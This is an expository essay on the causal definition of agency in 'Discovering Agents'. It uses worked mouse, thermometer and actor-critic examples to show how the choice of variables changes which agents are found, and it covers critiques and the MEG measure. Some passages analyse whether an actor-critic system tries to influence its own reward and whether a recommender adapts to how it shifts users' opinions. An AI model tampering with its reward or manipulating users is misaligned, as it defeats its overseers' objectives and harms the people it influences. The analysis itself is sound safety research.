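# Choosing variables and causal abstractions when applying agency definitions to neural networks

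## How a causal definition identifies an agent

Under a causal definition of agency, a system is an agent if it would behave differently were its actions to have different effects. AI safety researchers want such a definition because a machine that competently pursues a goal can be dangerous in ways that a simple tool is not, and because people who model these machines have often assumed which parts are the agents. In *Discovering Agents* (2022; journal version 2023), Kenton, Kumar and colleagues proposed what they describe as the first formal causal definition, along with a procedure for applying it to experimental data.

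The definition applies to a set of variables, such as an action, a position or a reward, and the causal links between them. An observer can quickly list sensible variables for a mouse looking for cheese. Choosing variables for a neural network is harder because the network contains a very large number of quantities, and none of them is labelled as a "goal" or "choice".

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many small units arranged in layers. Its input is a list of numbers. Each unit in the first layer multiplies these numbers by its weights, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a simple fixed rule to the sum (a common rule replaces negative numbers with zero). The result is the unit's activation. Each layer's activations are the next layer's inputs, and the last layer's activations are the network's output. Activations change with the input, but weights change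 only during training, when a program runs the network on many examples and shifts each weight slightly in whichever direction improves a score. A network that made the mouse's choice would take in numbers describing the mouse's surroundings and output one number, high for right and low for left.

### Variables, equations and interventions

A structural causal model is a set of variables with an equation for each, and the equation fixes how that variable depends on the others and on chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) has a convenient example with no chance in it, a gas grill:

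- Gas level = Gas connected × Gas knob
- Flame = Gas level × Igniter
- Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on

The knob, the gas level and the flame run from 0 (off) to 3 (high), and the meat from 0 (raw) to 3 (well done). The remaining variables are either 1 or 0. If someone connects the gas, turns the knob to 3, presses the igniter and puts the meat on, the equations give a flame of 3 and well-done meat.

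An intervention sets a variable from outside by replacing its equation in the model and leaving the other equations unchanged. If a cook forces the flame down to low without using the knob, "Flame = 1" replaces the flame's equation, and solving the equations again gives rare meat. The gas level stays at 3 because the intervention changes only the flame and what the flame affects. Someone who merely sees a low flame has reason to suspect that the knob is low, but the cook who set the flame by hand learns nothing about the knob. A soft intervention replaces the variable's equation with another equation instead of a constant, as when a mechanic fits a valve that lets through half the gas.

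Interventions also give the arrows in a causal diagram their meaning. An arrow runs from W to V if there is some way of fixing all the other variables by intervention under which a change in W still changes V. The knob has an arrow to the gas level. It has none to the meat, because once the cook holds the flame steady, turning the knob does nothing to the meat. (On a shorter list of variables, without the gas level and the flame, the knob would have an arrow to the meat.)

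### The firm and the rock

Kenton and colleagues define agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their policy (their rule for choosing actions) if their actions affected the world differently. They draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that agents act for reasons, in the sense that an agent acts as it does because it expects a certain result.

A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an example of an agent under the causal definition. If its customers became more sensitive to price, and the firm found out, it would probably choose a different price. A contrasting example is a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. It stops the water perfectly, but if someone widened the pipe, the rock would stay the same size.

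The definition therefore depends on what a system would do, as well as on what it does. In 2018, Laurent Orseau and colleagues proposed counting a system as an agent if referring to an objective compresses a description of its behaviour. Kenton and colleagues see two problems with that. The rock fits an objective very well, so the compression test may count it as an agent. And when a system only chooses between two options, the description of its behaviour is already too short to compress. The counterfactual test works in both cases, but it is harder to run, because a recording of past behaviour is not enough. Someone has to change the world and give the system a chance to learn of the change.

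The causal definition is also fairly easy to satisfy. It does not require self-awareness or planning, both of which Richard Ngo's 2020 account of goal-directed systems includes, and a mouse that goes left or right can meet it.

### The mouse and its mechanism variables

To run the test on a model, an experimenter has to represent changes in the policy and in how actions affect the world. An ordinary structural causal model represents both the policy and the effects of actions with equations rather than variables. Kenton and colleagues therefore pair each ordinary variable, which they call an object-level variable, with a mechanism variable. The mechanism variable's value is the rule or probability distribution that determines how the object-level variable depends on its causes.

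Their smallest example is a mouse that starts in the middle of a row of three squares and chooses to go left or right (the decision, D). The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the square it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite one. X is the square where it ends up. The cheese is in the right square with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise in the left one. U is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 otherwise. In the object-level causal graph, the arrows run D → X → U.

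D, X and U each have a mechanism variable, which Kenton and colleagues write with a tilde. D̃ is the mouse's decision rule, X̃ is the slipperiness of the ice (p), and Ũ is the distribution of the cheese (q).

A mouse that chooses to go right wins with probability 0.70. It can arrive on the right and find the cheese there (0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675), or slip to the left when the cheese is there (0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025). A mouse that chooses to go left wins with probability 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30. In general, the probability of winning by choosing right minus the probability of winning by choosing left is (2p − 1)(2q − 1), so the better choice depends only on whether p and q are on the same side of one half. Kenton and colleagues give the best choice for each combination of p and q, and the winning probabilities below are calculated from those values.

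| p (moves as chosen) | q (cheese on the right) | Going right wins | Going left wins | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.45 | right |
| 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.50 | either |

When q drops from 0.9 to 0.1, the two chances swap, and a mouse that notices the change will start going left. An arrow from Ũ to D̃ represents this response in the model.

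That arrow points against the order of events. Within a single episode, the mouse chooses before it reaches the cheese, so getting the cheese cannot cause the choice. Yet in a plain sense, the mouse goes right because of the cheese. Mechanism variables can express this without requiring an effect to precede its cause, because where the cheese tends to be influences the mouse's rule for choosing.

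Causal modellers usually assume that mechanisms do not respond to one another. For example, air gets colder with altitude by the same law in Nepal and the Netherlands, even though their altitudes differ. Kenton and colleagues do not make this assumption in general, and they treat a mechanism that responds to another as the first clue that an agent may be present.

They use repeated episodes to explain what setting or measuring a mechanism means in practice. Suppose an experimenter puts the mouse on the ice again and again, and the mouse can learn, but only from earlier episodes. An intervention on a mechanism is a change that holds in every episode, such as always putting down rougher ice, so the mouse has time to adapt to it. An intervention on an object-level variable happens in one episode, after the mouse's habits have settled. For example, the experimenter might pick the mouse up once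 and put it on the left square, and the mouse cannot adjust the rule it used in that episode. To measure the decision rule, the experimenter watches many episodes (strictly speaking, infinitely many) after the learning has converged.

### Finding the arrows

Algorithm 1 turns experimental results into a diagram with arrows, and Algorithm 2 turns the diagram into a list of decisions, utilities and agents.

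Algorithm 1 takes every ordered pair of variables, W and V, and fixes all the others by intervention. Calling the others Y, it draws an arrow from W to V if, for some setting y of the others and some pair of values w and w′,

P(V | do(Y = y, W = w)) ≠ P(V | do(Y = y, W = w′)).

Here "do" marks a value that the experimenter has imposed. The mouse model has three object-level variables and three mechanism variables, which make thirty ordered pairs.

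Most of the thirty possible arrows are quick to check. With the ice at p = 0.75, making the mouse choose right puts it on the right three times in four, and making it choose left puts it there one time in four, so D has an arrow to X. Varying D while holding X fixed doesn't change U, so D has no arrow to U. Moving the mouse after it has chosen doesn't change its choice, so X has no arrow to D. Each mechanism has an arrow to its own object-level variable. If an object-level variable had no mechanism, or more than one, the algorithm would stop and return an error.

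Now the mechanisms. With p at 0.75, moving q from 0.9 to 0.1 changes the mouse's rule from right to left, so there is an arrow from Ũ to D̃. With q at 0.9, changing p from 0.75 to 0.25 has the same effect on the rule, which gives an arrow from X̃ to D̃. In the other direction, training the mouse to go always left changes neither the ice nor the placing of the cheese. (If the person who puts out the cheese were watching the mouse and adjusting, there would be an arrow here too, and perhaps a second agent.)

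An experimenter can miss the mouse's response by changing one variable too little or by holding another at an uninformative value. If they moved q only from 0.9 to 0.6, they would see the mouse keep going right. If they held p at 0.5, they would see no motivated response to the cheese at all, because on that ice both choices are equally good. So although one response is enough to establish an arrow, the experimenter has to try every setting to establish that an arrow is absent.

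That means the procedure requires a lot of computation. Kenton summarized the paper on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research (zac_kenton, *Discovering Agents*, 2022). In the comments, he guessed that the running time grows with the square of the number of variables, though he said he had not considered the matter in detail. The number of pairs does grow at roughly that rate, but for each pair the published algorithm also runs through every combination of values of the remaining variables, and the number of combinations grows exponentially. Tom Everitt, a co-author of the paper, commented that the existence of practical algorithms is "almost irrelevant", since he sees the main value of the work in clarifying concepts.

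### Terminal edges, decisions and utilities

The mouse's rule responds to both the ice and the cheese, but the mouse is after only the cheese. Kenton and colleagues separate the two by cutting variables off from their effects. To cut a variable W off from its effect V, the experimenter changes V's mechanism so that V no longer depends on its causes. Because this changes a mechanism, the mouse can learn about it.

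An arrow from the mechanism of W to the mechanism of V is a terminal edge if it meets both of these conditions:

- V's mechanism still responds to W's mechanism after the experimenter has cut W off from everything W directly affects (at least one way of making the cut must leave a response);
- V's mechanism does not respond to W's mechanism once the experimenter has cut V off from everything V directly affects (no way of making the cut may leave a response).

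The edge from the cheese distribution to the decision rule is terminal because it meets both conditions. First, the decision rule still responds to the cheese distribution when U is cut off from its effects, since U affects nothing else in the model. Second, the response disappears when D is cut off from its effects. If a coin toss determines where the mouse ends up, regardless of its choice, every decision rule does equally well, so moving the cheese gives the mouse no reason to switch rules.

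The arrow from the ice to the decision rule disappears when the experimenter cuts X, the mouse's position, off from U. To do this, the experimenter hands out cheese by lottery, wherever the mouse is standing. Position mattered to the mouse only as a way of getting cheese, so it now has no reason to care how slippery the ice is, and changing p from 0.75 to 0.25 does not change its decision rule.

In *Discovering when an agent is present in a system*, written for general readers, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) describe a terminal edge as one that survives when the variable at its tail, W, loses its effects. This covers only the cut on W's side, not the cut on the side of V, the variable at the edge's head. If the cheese came in a refrigerated box that hardened the ice around it, the slipperiness of the floor, X, would respond to where the cheese tends to be, even if the mouse's position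 had no bearing on whether it ate. The ice is not adapting for the sake of anything, and the cut on V's side keeps X from counting as a decision.

Algorithm 2 then classifies the variables without further experiments. A variable is a decision if a terminal edge enters its mechanism, a utility (something the agent values for its own sake) if one leaves its mechanism, and a chance variable otherwise. Decisions and utilities belong to the same agent if terminal edges connect them, either directly or through other decisions and utilities. The mouse model has a single terminal edge, from Ũ to D̃, so D is a decision, U is a utility, X is a chance variable, and there is one agent.

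### What the correctness theorem assumes

Kenton and colleagues prove that the two algorithms recover the right answer for any system that really is a game between agents and that satisfies five assumptions. In plain words:

1. Agents do not overlap or fall apart. Draw a line from every decision to each of the same agent's utilities that it can affect without going through another of that agent's utilities. Each connected cluster of lines must belong to exactly one agent, and must contain at least one decision and one utility.
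2. Agents choose optimally. After any change to the mechanisms, every agent makes the best choice it can in every situation in which it might have to choose, given how the others choose. This implies that it has learned of the change.
3. Agents break ties in a fixed order. If several rules are equally good, the agent always takes the one that comes first on its list, so it never switches without a motive.
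4. Only decisions adapt to outcomes for the outcomes' own sake. No other variable's mechanism has a terminal edge coming in.
5. The experimenter can install any deterministic rule. For each variable, some intervention on its mechanism makes it depend on its causes in any way one likes.

The mouse example shows how the proof uses these assumptions. The fifth assumption lets the experimenter remove all chance, so that the mouse always lands where it chose to go and the cheese is always on the right. The optimal mouse then goes right, and when the experimenter moves the cheese so that it is always on the left, the optimal mouse goes left. The experimenter can create such an extreme contrast for any decision that has a causal path to a utility of its own agent, so the algorithms never miss such a decision. When the decision is cut off from its effects, all decision rules are equally good. The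 mouse then chooses by its fixed order and no longer responds to where the cheese is, as the definition of a terminal edge requires.

Kenton and colleagues identify the assumption about overlap as the restrictive one of the five, and they give two cases that violate it. In the first, a human and a robot assistant share a utility, and the procedure finds one agent instead of two. In the second, an agent's decision has no causal path to its own utility, and the procedure labels both the decision and the utility as chance variables.

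Kenton and colleagues call the other assumptions more benign, which seems generous towards the second, since no animal or trained machine chooses optimally in every situation. This causes limited trouble for finding arrows because the experimenter can use large contrasts; a mouse that cannot tell a winning chance of 0.525 from one of 0.475 may still tell 0.70 from 0.30. The cuts are more sensitive to suboptimal choices. Suppose a mouse keeps following the cheese out of habit after its choices have stopped making any difference. Its rule still responds to the cheese, so the edge is not terminal and D is not identified as a decision, even though the mouse pursued the cheese well while its choices mattered. Kenton and colleagues also offer a looser set of conditions under which the procedure should find any decision, at the risk of some false positives. The model must include a utility or something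 on the way to it, this variable must matter enough to the agent to shape its behaviour, and the experimenter must have interventions that change the best policy and that the agent can respond to. The looser set omits the assumption that the agent breaks ties in a fixed order, but the habitual mouse suggests that this assumption is needed.

### What the procedure takes as given

The theorem also assumes that someone has already divided the variables into object-level ones and mechanisms. In a comment on the forum summary, Ryan Carey objected that a physical system does not come with this division, and that without it there is no full procedure for identifying agents. He thought the definition did more to show how hard the problem is than to solve it. Everitt agreed that the formalism relies on the division, but pointed to an appendix of the paper that derives the division for repeated games.

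The appendix uses a bandit algorithm, a program that repeatedly picks one of several options and receives a reward. The example starts with separate variables for two rounds, where the second round's policy depends on the first round's option and reward. Removing that option and reward from the diagram leaves a direct arrow from the first round's reward mechanism to the second round's policy. The appendix then merges the two rounds' mechanisms, so that setting a merged mechanism sets it in both rounds and observing it means observing the second round's. The resulting diagram has the same shape as the mouse's, with an arrow from the reward mechanism to the policy. The division therefore follows from the object-level variables, provided that the game repeats and the analyst already knows what those variables are.

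In a comment on the *Discovering Agents* post, Roman Leventov doubted that the boundary is clear even then. A person can change a policy mid-episode in response to one event, and other people can anticipate this, so treating mechanisms as fixed within an episode may misdescribe agents that reflect and plan. He added that a mechanism is a product of the modeller's imagination if nobody can set it and it can be observed only through its object-level variable. Kenton and colleagues do not really dispute that one should be able to set mechanisms, since they advise using only variables, including mechanisms, that one clearly knows how to measure and set.

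This requirement is easy to meet for the mouse. An experimenter can see which way the mouse sets off, where it lands and whether it eats, and can block one side, move the mouse or withhold the cheese. The experimenter also controls the ice and where the cheese is placed, and can infer the mouse's decision rule from a record of many episodes. The experimenter can also impose a decision rule by keeping a barrier in place throughout.

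The analyst chooses the list of variables (D, X, U and their three mechanisms), and neither algorithm adds or removes any. The 2022 abstract doesn't mention this, but the journal abstract, which Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2024) reprinted in *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)*, adds that the algorithm discovers the presence of agents "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions". They acknowledge that how finely the analyst divides the system may affect whether any agents are found.

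## How the verdict changes when variables are dropped or merged

Kenton and colleagues point out that the labels "decision", "utility" and "chance" only have meaning relative to the variables in the model. If an analyst leaves out a utility but keeps the variables that directly affect it, Algorithm 2 labels those variables as utilities. If an analyst leaves out a decision but keeps the variables it directly affects, Algorithm 2 labels those as decisions. Kenton and colleagues call a choice of variables a "frame" and illustrate the point with a thermometer.

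### The thermometer

A designer draws a blueprint (B), someone builds a thermometer from it (T), and the thermometer's reading is either correct or not (C). The causal graph is B → T → C.

An analyst who includes all three variables finds that the designer's rule for drawing blueprints would change if builders followed a different convention for reading them (a change in T̃) or if people measured temperature on a different scale (a change in C̃). The designer cares about the convention only because it affects whether the reading is correct, so only the edge from C̃ is terminal. This makes B the decision and C the utility.

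If the analyst drops the blueprint B and includes only the thermometer T and C, a change of scale leads to a slightly different thermometer, so T is now the decision and C is still the utility. If the analyst includes only B and T, the designer appears to choose a blueprint to get a certain kind of thermometer, so B is the decision and T is the utility.

Two of these models differ on whether the temperature scale affects the thermometer's mechanism. The model that leaves out the blueprint has an arrow from C̃ to T̃, and the model that includes it does not. Kenton and colleagues explain that the two models are consistent because T̃ is a different object in each. With the blueprint included, T̃ is the rule that turns a blueprint into a thermometer. A builder who receives the old blueprint will build the old thermometer, whatever scale people now use. With the blueprint left out, T̃ is the distribution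 of finished thermometers, which the designer's choices have already shaped.

Algorithm 1's search for arrows produces the same result. To test for an arrow from C̃ to T̃, it holds every other variable in the model fixed. This prevents the designer from reacting to the new scale only if B and B̃ are in the model. Otherwise, the designer's reaction appears as a change in the thermometer.

### The mouse with variables missing

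Kenton and colleagues do not drop or merge variables in their mouse example, but it is small enough to work through by hand. The full model is D → X → U, where D is the mouse's choice, X is its position and U is whether it gets the cheese. The mouse ends up where it chose to go with probability p = 0.75, because it may slip on the ice, and the cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9.

Suppose an analyst leaves out U. The cheese is still there as part of the background, so changing p from 0.75 to 0.25 still makes the mouse switch from right to left, and there is an arrow from X̃ to D̃. In the full model, cutting X off from U removed this response. In the smaller model, X has no effects to cut, so the response remains. It disappears when a coin toss decides the mouse's position, so the arrow is terminal. D is therefore the decision and X is the utility, and the mouse appears to want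 to be on the right.

If the analyst leaves out D instead, X̃ becomes the overall chance that the mouse ends up on the right, which combines its decision rule with the effect of the ice. When q is 0.9, the mouse chooses right and ends up there with probability 0.75. When q is 0.1, it chooses left and ends up on the right with probability 0.25. X̃ therefore responds to Ũ. It stops responding if the experimenter hands out cheese by lottery, so the arrow from Ũ to X̃ is also terminal, and the mouse's position is now the decision.

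Leaving out X changes no labels. Ũ is then the chance of winning for each choice (0.70 for right and 0.30 for left), and a change in the ice counts as a change in Ũ.

If the model includes only D, there is no second mechanism for the decision rule to respond to. The procedure therefore finds no agent, although the mouse behaves exactly as before.

| Variables in the model | Decision | Utility | Agents found |
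|---|---|---|---|
| D, X, U | D | U | 1 |
| D, X | D | X | 1 |
| X, U | X | U | 1 |
| D, U | D | U | 1 |
| D | none | none | 0 |

The rows with two variables also depend on background conditions. If U is missing and the cheese is equally likely to be on either side, the mouse has no reason to prefer a square, so it does not respond to any change in the ice and the procedure finds no agent. The same happens if D is missing and p is 0.5, because the mouse then has a 50% chance of ending up on the right whatever it chooses. An analyst with the full model would discover the mouse's response by varying q and p, but leaving a variable out also removes the experiments that vary its mechanism.

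Merging the values of a variable can hide an agent too. If the analyst replaces D and X with a variable for whether the mouse has left the middle square, that variable is always true. Moving the cheese doesn't change it, so the procedure finds nothing that adapts.

### An actor and a critic

The next example concerns whether a machine learning system is trying to influence its own reward. In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards which actions to take. An actor-critic system does this with two components. The critic predicts the reward for each possible action, giving a list of numbers, Q. The actor picks an action, A, that the critic rates highly. The action affects the state of the world, S, which determines the reward, R.

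Kenton and colleagues give each component its own utility. The actor's utility, Y, is the critic's prediction for the chosen action. The critic's utility is W = −(R − Y)², which is highest when the prediction Y equals the reward R.

Suppose such a system controls the mouse's movements, with the cheese as the reward. A critic trained on the results of both choices assigns 0.70 to going right and 0.30 to going left, and the actor goes right. If the experimenter moves most of the cheese to the left, the critic's numbers swap after further training, and the actor goes left. But if the experimenter freezes the critic's numbers before moving the cheese, the actor keeps going right.

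The procedure therefore draws an arrow from the state's mechanism to the critic's rule but not to the actor's rule. It finds two agents, an actor that pursues Y and a critic that pursues W, and neither has the reward as its utility.

It is easy to draw a different diagram of the same six variables in which only the critic is an agent and the actor's choice is a chance variable. Kenton and colleagues report that Paul Christiano raised this case in a private communication in 2019, as a reason to doubt conclusions about incentives based on such diagrams. An existing method for single-agent diagrams identifies variables on a path from the agent's decision to its utility, since the agent may have a reason to control them. In this diagram, the path from Q to W goes through Y but not through S or R. Someone using the method would therefore conclude that the system is not trying to influence the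 state or the reward, which is wrong in any practical sense.

This diagram has suitable variables but wrongly labels the actor's choice as a chance variable. The label is wrong because the actor's rule adapts to the critic's. Running the two algorithms on the six variables would reveal the mistake.

Kenton and colleagues also give a simpler diagram with only A, S and R. It has one agent, which chooses A to obtain R, and the method for single-agent diagrams correctly shows that this agent has a reason to control the state and the reward. They regard the diagram as an accurate but less detailed description of the same system.

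| Diagram | Variables | Agents | Does the system try to influence its reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Q, A, Y, W, S, R | An actor pursuing Y and a critic pursuing W | The single-agent method does not apply |
| Mislabelled | Q, A, Y, W, S, R | A critic pursuing W | No, which is wrong |
| Coarse | A, S, R | One agent pursuing R | Yes |

The full and coarse diagrams are both accurate, but they show different numbers of agents with different objectives. The coarse diagram gives an engineer a clearer answer about whether the system will tamper with its reward. Someone looking only at the full diagram could see that neither agent has R as its utility and be wrongly reassured. Kenton and colleagues say that a method for several agents would have to capture the joint influence of the actor and critic, and they leave its development to others.

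The arrows between mechanisms contain some of the missing information. A change in how actions affect the state changes the critic's rule, which in turn changes the actor's rule. Kenton and colleagues interpret a similar chain in a content recommender as goal-directed influence. The recommender tries to maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, a design that other researchers had proposed so that it would have no incentive to change those opinions. However, if the predictions come from data on past users, a change in how people react to the content will change the predictions, and then the recommendations. The system is therefore adapting to how it influences people, although the ordinary diagram does not show this. On the same reading, the full actor-critic system is trying to influence its reward, even though neither of its two agents has the reward as its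 utility.

### When the choice of variables matters

In the thermometer example, the labels move along a chain, but each model still contains one agent, which does something early in the chain for the sake of something later. An analyst who knows which variables are missing can predict where the labels will move. The relabelling is harmless if the question is whether anything in the system adapts for the sake of an outcome.

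The relabelling matters more if the analyst wants to predict behaviour in new conditions. In the model without U, being on the right counts as the mouse's goal, although the mouse wants it only as a means to another goal. This description works while most of the cheese is on the right, but it gives the wrong prediction once someone moves the cheese.

Merging variables can by itself change how many agents the procedure finds. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) describes two mice that smell the same cheese and move at the same time. In the cooperative version, both benefit when either one reaches it. If an analyst records each mouse's meal separately and the experimenter starts feeding one mouse only when it goes left, that mouse will change its decision rule. The other mouse will not, as long as the first mouse's rule is held fixed for the test, so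 the procedure finds two agents. If the analyst instead merges the meals into a single variable, "the mice are fed", both decision rules respond to changes in its mechanism. Terminal edges then connect both decisions to one utility, and the procedure finds one agent, as it does for a human and a robot assistant with a shared utility.

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) draw a much more general conclusion from cases like these. They start with four conditions for agency, which are that the system has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue it. They argue that an observer can judge each condition only after making a further, arbitrary choice. For the source of action, they rely on Kenton and colleagues and claim that in some cases an observer would find an agent using one plausible set of causal variables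 and no agent using another. For the boundary, one of their examples is a learning algorithm that uses a neural network, where an observer could count either the whole network or only its last few layers as part of the agent. They describe their argument as purely philosophical and do not offer a formal proof.

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects to this view on the grounds that if agency depends on the observer's frame, it is a property of a perspective rather than an objective feature of a system. The paper proposes looking instead at how a system processes information, and reserves genuine agency for the highest of three classes of processing.

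The mouse and the thermometer partly support Abel and colleagues, but not the idea that an observer can get any verdict by choosing suitable variables. Once the variables are fixed, experiments determine the verdict. A rock blocking a water pipe isn't an agent under any selection from its size, the pipe's width and the water flow, because its size doesn't respond to the other two. Observers who use different variables can also often explain each other's results, as with the two meanings of T̃. So "arbitrary" seems too strong a word for the choice of variables, although Abel and colleagues are right that the choice needs a justification. They leave open how to choose a frame, but suggest, as one option, preferring frames that predict or explain more.

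### Measuring goal-directedness by degrees

Some of the trouble may come from asking for a yes or no. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) instead proposes a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It shares two authors with *Discovering Agents* and, like that paper, builds on Dennett, but it emphasises his view that attributing a goal to a system makes sense when doing so helps to predict what the system does.

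To compute the score for a known utility function, the analyst first needs to work out what a system pursuing that utility would do. Real systems have different levels of skill, so the analyst considers every average utility that the system could achieve. For each one, the analyst finds the most random policy that achieves it. This gives a set of model policies, ranging from random behaviour to the best possible behaviour (and also the worst possible). The analyst then picks the model policy that best predicts the system's actual choices, and measures how much better it does than guessing uniformly:

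MEG(π) = max over π* of E_π [ Σ_D ( log π*(D | Pa_D) − log(1/n_D) ) ].

π is the system's actual policy, π* is one of the model policies, and E_π is the average over the system's actual behavior. The sum runs over the decisions D, Pa_D are the variables that directly affect D, and n_D is the number of options at D. With a single decision, the model policies choose each option with probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility), where β measures how reliably the system picks the better option.

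In the paper's example, a mouse sees which side the cheese is on and goes towards it with probability 0.8. The best model policy does so with the same probability. Its average log probability is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a uniform guess, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. These numbers use natural logarithms. In bits, the two mice score 0.28 and 1.

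The same formula can be applied to the mouse on the ice. With D as the decision, the optimal mouse always goes right, the best model policy predicts this with certainty, and the score is

log₂ 1 − log₂ ½ = 1 bit.

If the analyst leaves out D and treats X as the decision, the mouse ends up on the right only 75% of the time. The best model policy does the same, and the score falls to

0.75 log₂ 0.75 + 0.25 log₂ 0.25 + 1 ≈ 0.19 bits.

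(The resemblance to the paper's 0.19, which is in different units, is a coincidence.) The mouse is as competent as before, but without D the formula can't distinguish a slip on the ice from a mistake by the mouse.

MacDermott and colleagues suggest interpreting the score as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one. At 1 bit per episode, ten episodes favour the goal-directed policy by 1,024 to 1. After the drop to 0.19 bits, they favour it by only about 4 to 1 on average. An analyst who sees only positions therefore needs about five times as many episodes to reach the same conclusion as one who sees choices.

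Replacing a utility with something that leads to it is safer. MacDermott and colleagues also define a score for a set of target variables as the highest score for any utility function over them. They prove that if a decision can affect a target only through some intermediate variables, the score for the intermediate variables is at least as high as the score for the target. The proof assigns each intermediate outcome the average utility that follows from it. For the mouse on the ice, the right square gets a value of 0.9 and the left square 0.1. Every policy then has the same average utility as before, so a model that predicted the mouse well in terms of cheese predicts it just as well in terms of position. Dropping U therefore does not hide the mouse's goal-directedness from the graded measure, but the measure does not show that the mouse wants the right square only for the cheese.

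The score also depends on how finely the analyst divides the options. Suppose the analyst splits "right" into two options, depending on which paw the mouse moves first, and leaves "left" as one. Both ways of going right are equally good, so the best model policy gives each a probability of one half, while a uniform guess gives each one third. The score for a mouse that always goes right falls from 1 bit to log₂ 3 − 1, or about 0.58 bits, because a mouse choosing uniformly among the three options would go right two thirds of the time, up from half.

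MacDermott and colleagues found that the score also depends on which goal the analyst chooses to test. They simulated a small grid where an agent has to reach a goal region while avoiding a cliff, and computed scores for optimal policies as the goal region grew. With the true reward as the utility, the score was 37.8 for a goal of one square, 16.8 for three squares and 18.9 for four. When a program searched for the utility function that best explained the behaviour, the score stayed between 32.1 and 35.4. The policy headed for the nearest goal squares, so it looked strongly directed towards those squares, although the reward was the same anywhere in the region.

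The graded measure, MEG, removes one dependence on the analyst. MacDermott and colleagues point out that essentially the same causal model can be written with or without mechanism variables, and that Kenton and colleagues' algorithm finds an agent only in the version that has them. MEG gives both versions the same score. However, it uses only the system's behaviour in the conditions the analyst observed. On the ice, a mouse that goes right out of rigid habit therefore scores 1 bit, the same as a mouse that would follow the cheese if it moved, whereas the test in *Discovering Agents* tells them apart. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest that computing the score under interventions might fix it.

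They also acknowledge that MEG is "highly dependent" on the choice of variables. If the target is the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because some utility function always rewards exactly those actions. For this reason, they say, measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it outputs would not be very insightful. But if a system strongly pursues something that nobody measured, its score may be misleadingly low, so they warn against treating a lack of evidence as a lack of goal-directedness.

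Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that no measure of goal-directedness can be called objective. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want that particular piece, any piece, or simply not to be hungry, and they see no general way to distinguish a goal from a slightly more detailed version of it. In their view, a score only measures how well a formal model fits a system. But an experimenter could test some of the questions they raise, such as whether the mouse would run after a replacement piece, or would still go for cheese it could only eat later. Their objection is stronger where two goals lead to the same behaviour in every test anyone can run, or where the analyst's variables do not distinguish them.

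Looking inside a neural network may be another way to find the right variables. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that reverse-engineering the algorithm a network has learned might make it possible to infer which variables it is goal-directed towards, in a way that still holds when conditions change. In 2024 they thought this kind of research was in its infancy and behavioural measures were more practical, but they hoped to apply MEG to utility functions that take a network's internal activations as input.

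## Which variable counts as a trained network's policy

In the causal test, an analyst checks whether a system's policy changes when the effects of its actions change. After training, a network's weights are fixed, and so is the function from its inputs to its outputs. If that function is the policy, a frozen network cannot adapt. But some of its inputs may carry information about how the world works, and then its behaviour in otherwise identical situations does change with the world. Before running the test, the analyst has to decide which of these quantities are object-level variables, with a value in each episode, and which belong to the mechanism that determines the network's choice.

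### Adaptation through training

Kenton and colleagues usually treat the fixed function as the policy. In one of their examples, a thermostat controls a heater that has been altered to cool the room. The thermostat still switches the heater on when the room is cold, so it is not an agent on its own. If its designers had known about the alteration, they would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning. Most trained policies would change only if someone retrained them in a different environment, so the training process counts as an agent and the learned policy generally does not. They admit that having to include the creation process may seem inconvenient, but think simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from it.

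In the comments on the forum summary by Kenton and colleagues, Ryan Carey asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, and whether an ant's decision to fight comes from a representation of a desire to save its queen. Tom Everitt compared both to the thermostat, because they would be different if evolution had happened in a different world. He contrasted them with "proper agents", which are agentic in themselves. Humans would qualify because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again. The ant probably would not qualify. He described his thoughts as half-developed.

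Roman Leventov, commenting on the same work by Kenton and colleagues, objected that most readers think of agents as physical systems, so it is counterintuitive to call a system plus its creation process an agent. He also noted that a "learnt policy" could be a description of behaviour or a physical copy of that description on a storage device, and that neither is intuitively an agent.

The procedure needs a specification of when the experimenter changes the world and how the policy can respond, but it does not need to settle which of these things is the real agent. Game theorists distinguish pre-policy interventions, which happen before the players choose their policies, from post-policy interventions, which happen afterwards and without the players' knowledge. If an engineer moves the cheese and then trains a new network, the learned rule adapts to the new location, whereas moving the cheese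 after training leaves the rule unchanged. Both results are correct, the first for a pre-policy intervention and the second for a post-policy one.

### Three policies with fixed weights

The harder cases are networks that respond to a change after training has ended. Consider three policies, all with fixed weights:

- One learned in a row of three squares where the cheese was always on the left. It always goes left, even after someone moves the cheese to the right.
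- Another had the same training but can see the row, and it happened to learn to go wherever it sees cheese. When someone moves the cheese, it changes direction.
- The last is a language model that controls a character in a simulated open world. Someone lowers the simulation's gravity. The model observes the effects, reasons about them in text, and starts to move the character differently.

If the policy is the whole function from inputs to outputs, no change in the world alters it in any of the three cases, so the procedure finds no agent. This seems right for the policy that always goes left but odd for the language model.

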